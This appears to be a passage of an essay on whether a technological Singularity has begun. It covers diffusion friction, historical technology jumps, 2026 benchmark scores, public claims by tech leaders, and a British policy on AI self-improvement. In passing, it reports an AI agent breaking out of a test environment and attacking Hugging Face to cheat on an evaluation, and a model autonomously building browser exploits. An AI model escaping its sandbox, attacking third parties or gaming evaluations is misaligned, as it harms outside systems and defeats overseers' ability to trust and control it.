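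The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who also commented on Vinge's idea for Hanson, thought that "a simple resistive term" would make any singularity finite. Physicists add such terms to their equations to account for friction. The friction Benford had in mind included power failures and the anger of people left behind.

Friction can turn a sudden jump in technology into gradual economic change. Suppose an invention appears overnight that would double the world's output if everyone used it fully, and the world closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year. Output would be 10% higher after one year, 41% higher after five and 65% higher after ten. The economy would at first grow several times faster than usual, but it would change little from one day to the next.

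This result assumes that the world keeps closing only a tenth of the gap at a time. Vinge replied to Benford that superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people who stayed behind. He also expected new technologies to be so superior, and so easy to install, that companies would have to adopt them even after investing heavily in the old ones. If machines did the installing and the world closed half the gap every month, 88% of the change would be complete in three months. More had allowed for something similar, expecting physical changes to take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" came first. He and Vinge agreed that the world of 1998 was slow to change, but disagreed about whether it would still be slow once superhuman minds were at work in it.

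### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known recent argument that AI's effects will be gradual. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They contrast their view with visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They mean "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A sudden leap next year would refute the prediction, but the description might still be accurate for 2025.

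The spread of a technology can be divided into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. A record benchmark score is evidence only about invention.

A new technology can take decades to spread. The economist Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York. They took about two more decades to supply half. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor in the same place. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

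In a later set of slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, and adaptation, such as "extreme personalization". He sees a "big gap between models and products" and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the name because Narayanan seemed, in an interview, to describe a fairly near future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The post doubts that such systems would be "normal". This is a fair complaint about the word, but it does not refute the argument about pace, because companies could take years to trust a machine even if it made better decisions than any executive.

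A more serious objection is that AI can help to spread itself, which electricity could not. People had to redesign factories and train staff to use electric motors, whereas an AI system can write the product that contains it, connect that product to a company's records and answer employees' questions about it. Innovation and diffusion would then speed up along with invention.

This would not shorten every delay. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years whoever runs it. If a city wants public hearings before it allows driverless lorries, better lorries will not make the hearings go faster. AI can shorten steps that are slow because they take a lot of work, but it can do less about delays caused by biology or by people wanting a say. Nobody knows how much of the usual delay comes from each cause.

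Mathematics suggests how quickly things can move when almost nobody else has to cooperate, since a proof needs no factory, licence or customer. Less than a week after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Slow adoption can also make a new technology more dangerous. More's friction delays the benefits of AI but may not delay the harms. Software developers often publish security fixes before users have received them, and an attacker can study a fix to find the weakness it repairs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test of GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. It used such fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. These attacks would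 be useless if everyone installed fixes immediately.

### Ten large jumps in history

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, to help judge whether AI is likely to make one. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800:

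(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

At the old rate, the rise of 200 would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers classed jumps of more than ten years as moderate and jumps of more than a hundred as large. They called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from an established trend, which excluded many cases where the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to extrapolate with confidence.

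*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that, across 38 trends, ten events caused large robust jumps and another 53 caused smaller or less clear ones.

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | From 13 to 62.5 metres |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
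| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message across the Atlantic | From over a week to hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Much faster again |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached | From about 1 mile to 25 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly doubled |
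| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to TNT | From about 2 to 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, down from 14 hours |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | To over 90 K, about three times the limit that theory had seemed to set |

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the results cannot show how common jumps are in general. Even in this sample, only 32% of the trends had a large robust jump, and these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

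Of the ten jumps, nuclear weapons changed the world, but several others changed it very little. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. American deaths from syphilis were already falling fast before penicillin came into wide use. Whitney's cotton gin may have caused a moderate jump in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but American cotton production was growing just as fast before it as after. Grace's impression was that fame and discontinuity were only loosely related.

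Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the small and unclear ones, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. A single engineer can sometimes build a huge ship just by deciding to, but nobody can raise a whole industry's output that way. This gives More some support, since the effects he had in mind involve whole industries.

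Transatlantic flight shows how smooth progress can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the fastest liners. Planes kept getting faster, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane had enough range. By then planes were about four times as fast. Anyone who compared the speeds of planes and ships could have predicted a jump.

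AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose hospitals refuse to let an AI treat patients unsupervised until it makes fewer mistakes than a doctor. The AI might improve smoothly on every measure for years with little effect on how hospitals work, and then its knowledge and speed might all become useful at once when it met the standard.

General intelligence may also have a threshold. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an argument that compares humans with chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA but have built nothing like a civilisation. This "lightly suggests" that a machine might become far more powerful "once the last gear is added". The comparison is weak evidence because it rests on a single case.

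Grace also found that faster growth tended to follow jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, the progress after a jump may matter more than the jump itself.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher expects. Measured against a straight line or an exponential, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Some forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

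### The same yardstick in 2026

Grace found no substantial jump in either of the two AI trends in the study. By the same standard, there was none in 2026. Epoch AI, another research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate, and AI Impacts would also subtract the time since Astra's release.

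Claude Fable 5 held the record in June, at 162.5. Over the next five months the record rose by 11.5 points, about ten months of progress at the trend rate, so it ended up about five months ahead of the trend. A moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard would have required 140 points more than expected. Epoch also changed its scoring method during this period, which moved most of the stronger models' scores by about a point. Bogaart and colleagues call the new record notable but "just one data point".

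However, measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look small if progress was already fast. GPT-4 scored 126 on this index in March 2023. Suppose another company had released Fable 5.2 the next day. The 48-point jump would have equaled about eight years of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models without step-by-step reasoning, or three and a half years at the current rate. Both figures fall short of the ten years required for even a moderate jump, though people who used both models would have called the change a revolution.

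The rate depends on where one divides the data. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI divided it at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. Five points could therefore represent four to ten months of progress. A difference of five points is also within the uncertainty of a single score, since the 90% range for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159 to 166.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of AI progress. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the rest. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures, and the best fit for these was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

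The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code, without outside tools. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train their models to improve. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not have shown up.

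2026 looks like a much sharper break on ARC-AGI-3 than on Epoch's index. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve all the environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. In the same eight months, the record on Epoch's index rose from 159 to 174, which is about thirteen months of progress.

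A score that runs from 0 to 100% can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump. In a common model of test results, which Epoch uses for its mathematics index, the chance of passing a task is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose every task has a difficulty of 0, and ability rises steadily so that the score goes from 1% to 79% in eight months.

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
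| Ability | −4.6 | −3.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Score | 1% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 79% |

The score rises by 3 percentage points in the first two months and by 33 in the last two, though ability rises by the same amount in both periods. The models may therefore have improved steadily, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether they did. AI Impacts' method cannot be used to tell either, because it needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend and the test was new in March.

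The test setup also affects scores. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, both within one month.

### From code to finished software

Programming is a good place to compare ability with output, because AI is very good at it and developers adopted it early. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

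A bottleneck would explain the difference. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, with nothing else changing, then coding must have been about 36% of the work that goes into a release. Developers also have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. On these figures, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The 56% limit is based on the highest figure for coding activity, and a lower figure would raise it. Developers may also have written a lot of code that nobody needed, in which case there is less of a bottleneck than the figures suggest.

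This is roughly what More and Narayanan would expect. But the figures cover an early period, and people are adopting AI quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. Cheap and widespread use removes two of the usual reasons for delay, though it does not prove that companies have adapted their work to AI.

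Some organisations are already struggling to keep up. In November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a rise in computer failures. The organisations affected mostly blamed AI overloading their systems, or security fixes that staff had to install in a hurry, rather than attacks. If this continues, the friction More described might cause breakdowns as well as delays.

Future scores on Epoch's index could show whether AI itself has moved to a faster trend. If the record score returns to the old trend line of 14 points a year, it will be about 182 in November 2027. If it keeps rising as fast as it has since June 2026, it will be about 201. Neither result would show that the rest of the world was speeding up.

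The delay between a new ability and its effects is a better guide to whether jumps in technology make jumps in the world. More's view would gain support if companies took as long to make good use of each new generation of AI as they did with the last, however capable the models became. Vinge's view would look more accurate if the delay shrank from years to months across many industries, including those that deal in physical goods. Vinge suggested two other signs in 1998: the best research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and people who lost their jobs to machines would stop finding new ones in other sectors.

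In software, the test could come sooner. If releases rose by much more than 56%, faster coding alone could not explain the rise, and AI would probably have started to speed up testing, decisions and approvals too.

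## How the criteria sort the same cases, and whether the Singularity has begun

The table below applies the four criteria, and the view that no line exists, to the seven test cases and to the AI systems of December 2026. In the first four columns, "yes" means that the case is Singularity-level. The no-line view sets no such threshold, so "yes" in the last column means that the case belongs to a long transition already under way.

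| Case | Superhuman mind | Speed of change | Improves itself without people | Unpredictable future | No line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written language | No: people do the thinking | No: spread over millennia | No: people improved it | No: people could still plan | Yes: an early stage |
| Researcher with a 1993 workstation | No: test scores are not enough | No: 1994 was much like 1993 | No: engineers designed the next one | No: budgets still worked | Yes: a later stage |
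| Large company | Unclear: superhuman only at work that divides | No: the economy takes years to double | No: staff do the improving | No: people plan around companies | Yes: already a superintelligence |
| Superhuman chess program | No: one game | No: only chess changed | No: people write the next version | No: it will win | Yes: one more aid |
| Molecular manufacturing | No: humans are still the cleverest | Unclear: depends on design work | No: copies itself, does not improve | Unclear: depends on who uses it | Unclear: adds power, not thought |
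| Sped-up human mind | Unclear: faster, not better | Unclear: depends on the number of copies | Unclear: might find a method | Unclear: known aims, unknown results | Yes: a person with more time |
| AI that designs its successors | Unclear: may be poor at other things | Unclear: depends on time per generation | Yes, unless the gains shrink | Unclear: a slow loop is predictable | Yes: the next step |
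| AI systems of December 2026 | Unclear: depends how one combines fields | No: growth is still ordinary | No: people still set priorities | No: surprises, but plans still work | Yes: the current stage |

People who see no line between augmentation and the Singularity answer yes in almost every case, so their view barely distinguishes the cases. The four criteria give the same answer for writing, the workstation and the chess program. For the other cases, they give different answers or none gives a clear one.

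### Companies, factories and fast minds

The company is a problem only for the first criterion. One way to exclude ordinary companies is to compare a candidate mind with human organisations as well as individuals. But AI would then have to outdo an aircraft maker and not just an aircraft engineer. In mathematics it has arguably met that standard already, because the whole profession had failed since the late 1970s to settle whether VP equals VNP. An AI that designed an airliner by itself and got it certified would be a comparable result in industry.

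People who agree on all the facts about molecular manufacturing can still disagree about whether it would be a Singularity. Bostrom thought it would take several years before most things were made this way, and he did not count that as a singularity. Electric motors took nearly four decades after Edison's first New York power station to supply half the power in American factories, so a switch to molecular manufacturing in five years would be more than seven times as fast. Anyone whose threshold is "faster than any earlier technology" would probably call that a Singularity, so Bostrom's threshold must have been higher. Under the first and third criteria, it would not be a Singularity at any speed, because people would still design every product.

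The sped-up human mind is unclear by all four criteria, mostly because the description does not include the number of copies. A single fast mind might produce a theory in an afternoon and then wait years for someone to build the experiment to test it. A thousand copies running at a hundred times normal speed would do 100,000 years of mental work each year, and if copies were easy to make, there could soon be millions.

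Prediction is difficult here because the copy would age so quickly. At Vinge's speed-up of a million, it would be 19,000 years older after a week, and nobody knows what a person would want by then. We would still know what the original person wanted, which is more than we might know about a new kind of machine.

### Dropping the word

Bostrom called it "a purely verbal question" whether a superhuman mind would count as a singularity if the future were still foreseeable. A dispute is verbal if both sides expect the same events and disagree only about what to call them. One way to test this is to have each side describe what it expects to happen without using the disputed word, and see whether they still disagree.

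Vinge and Chalmers seem to disagree about the sped-up mind. Vinge called it a form of superhumanity, while Chalmers stipulated that extra speed is not extra intelligence. The disagreement also involves the words "superhuman" and "intelligent", so forbidding only "Singularity" does not remove it. Without all three words, both would agree that the sped-up copy thinks much faster than anyone else but has no ideas that the original mind could not have had with enough time. They might still disagree about how much such a mind would achieve, which is a separate question.

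More's slogan, "a Surge, not a Singularity", reflects a disagreement with Vinge about how quickly a superhuman mind would change the world, rather than about a name. Suppose such a mind appeared tomorrow and robots were no better than they are now. More would expect most factories to look much the same a year later, because the mind would have to work through slower organisations. Vinge expected superhumans to have their own infrastructure soon, so he would probably predict more change. Both could state their forecasts without using either word, and anyone could check them by looking at the factories.

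### Who says it has begun

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (reposted in Clark, 2025). In the next sentence he says humanity is only "close to" digital superintelligence, so his claim does not depend on a superhuman mind already existing. He describes existing systems as "smarter than people in many ways" and able to amplify people's output, which is augmentation.

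According to *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (fasterplease), Altman based his forecast on feedback loops in which AI improves research, and the research produces better AI and robots. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, treated the event horizon as the point where AI begins to improve itself. This is the third criterion without its hardest condition, since a loop can begin while people still do most of the work.

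In July 2026 Altman was more definite. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." But in a podcast released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Taken literally, this means the Singularity had not yet begun, which contradicts what he had said just over four months earlier.

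The two statements are probably compatible if the word is set aside. In December he was talking about models "much smarter than people" and "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and his July remarks did not imply that either had arrived. His use of the word seems to have changed more than his forecast.

Altman also relies on more than one criterion in the December interview. He wanted governments to cap how far models may exceed human intelligence, because he thought people should still be able to "make good predictions about the future". On this view, policy could keep the prediction horizon at a distance. He said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029, yet he predicted that the common cold would disappear and that people in 20 or 30 years would be amazed at how badly we live now. He did not expect the cap to be permanent, because he thought people would get smarter too.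 The horizon could therefore recede as the people making the predictions improved.

Elon Musk changed his reasons more often. In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). At Davos that month he said there might be AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). By his account, then, the Singularity began before there was an AI smarter than any human.

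In February, Elon Musk saw the beginning of the Singularity in a social network where AI agents talk to each other (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In July, he wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about AI advances. These included an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

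On 22 November he reportedly gave two reasons for welcoming readers to the Singularity: a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software, and that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item reposted by srmanuel (2026) in *Welcome to the Singularity*. A safer car meets none of the four criteria. Superintelligence would meet the first, but he offered no measurement. He also has a poor record of predicting AI progress. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

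The best-supported claim that the Singularity has begun came from the founders of the payment company Stripe, Patrick and John Collison, who told investors in August that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, gives the figures behind the claim. Incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies more than doubled, sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, and the median new customer earned 50% more than its predecessor had at the same stage.

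This applies the speed criterion to actual data, but the data cover only Stripe's customers, not the whole economy. Kahn also cites an analysis of census figures in which one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms was roughly flat. If AI lets one person do work that used to need several, that is a large effect, but it is the kind we would expect from augmentation.

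Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the Singularity had begun this year. According to Kahn, Clark credited Vinge with defining it as the point when science moves too fast for humans to keep up easily. Vinge did expect science to move that fast, but as a result of superhuman minds. Clark has a good case in mathematics, where OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October on more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians may need years to understand them. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

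Kurzweil has not joined them. In September, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still expected the Singularity, a merger of human and artificial intelligence, in 2045. But Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him as saying that putting language inside a machine has "already been done" and is "a way of us expanding who we are". If expanding how we think is "the definition of humans", as he adds, then the merger began long ago and 2045 is one point in a continuous process, which is close to the no-line view.

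### Who denies it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk in the summer with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that they had not defined the term, then tries several definitions himself. He finds that people can still switch AI off, have not merged with it, and can still make predictions about the future. To judge whether AI matches the machine Good described, he uses his earlier list of ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and he counts at most two that current AI can do. He wrote this before the autumn's proofs, so the count may be out of date, but even a much higher score would fall short of Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass humans in all intellectual activities.

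Marcus's view that the Singularity has not begun is harder to defend than the opposite view, because he has to reject every definition under which it has begun, and his opponents need only one of them to fit.

Brian Jackson, an analyst quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, had a different reason. He thought the Hugging Face attack did not qualify because the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI could shut them down. He required autonomy in the sense of acting without direction, with AI "setting its own goals" and sustaining itself. Machines that designed ever better successors on request would meet the third criterion but not Jackson's.

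AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, says that people have used the word "Singularity" inconsistently and that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

### The British warning

The British government has adopted one of the criteria without using the word "Singularity". On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes this as the point where AI can "improve itself without human direction" in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham wants other countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

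The warning followed a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises its figures:

- AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, with people supervising. In February the share was under 1%.
- Each OpenAI researcher directs, on average, nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.
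- METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before because of this.

These changes are large, but they do not show that people are unnecessary. Progress could double even if people still did half the work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as Burnham's warning, says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

The tipping point is not precisely defined. The statement describes AI development that involves "little or no human at all", but little human involvement is very different from none, because any share of the work that still needs people limits how fast research can go.

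"Without human direction" is also ambiguous. The institute defines recursive self-improvement as full automation, with no human intervention needed. A laboratory could reach that point and still have a manager who could stop the machines. It might then satisfy Burnham's first proposed guardrail, that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, even though it had passed the tipping point by the institute's definition. The ambiguity may help politicians, because governments can agree on keeping control before they agree on how much research to automate, but an inspector would need to know whether to check for human control or for full automation.

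### What a public threshold would need

A public threshold needs a measure that outsiders can observe. Anthropic's 26% is a start, but the company decides what counts as leading a project. An inspector could instead pick finished research projects at random and check how many had needed a person. If none of 100 had, the true share of projects that need a person would probably be below 3%. Even then, people could limit the speed-up to about 33 times if the projects that needed them contained 3% of the work.

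A criterion also needs a threshold and a checking date set in advance. Stripe's founders named an exact date and had figures to support it, but they announced it after seeing the figures. Musk announced the Singularity at least four times in 2026, each time in response to something that had just happened. Checking on fixed dates, such as the last day of June and December, would prevent anyone from choosing a convenient moment.

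Repeated checks can make a false alarm likely even if each check is rarely wrong. Suppose each check has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting that the threshold has been crossed, and the errors are independent. Monthly checks would have a 91% chance of producing at least one false alarm within ten years. Checking twice a year would reduce this to 33%, and also requiring two positive results in a row would reduce it to under 1%. In practice, that last figure would be higher, because a faulty measure is likely to be wrong in the same way twice.

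Requiring two positive results six months apart reduces false alarms but delays detection. That delay would be acceptable for a transition that took ten years. But if Vinge was right that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours, it could be over before the first inspection.
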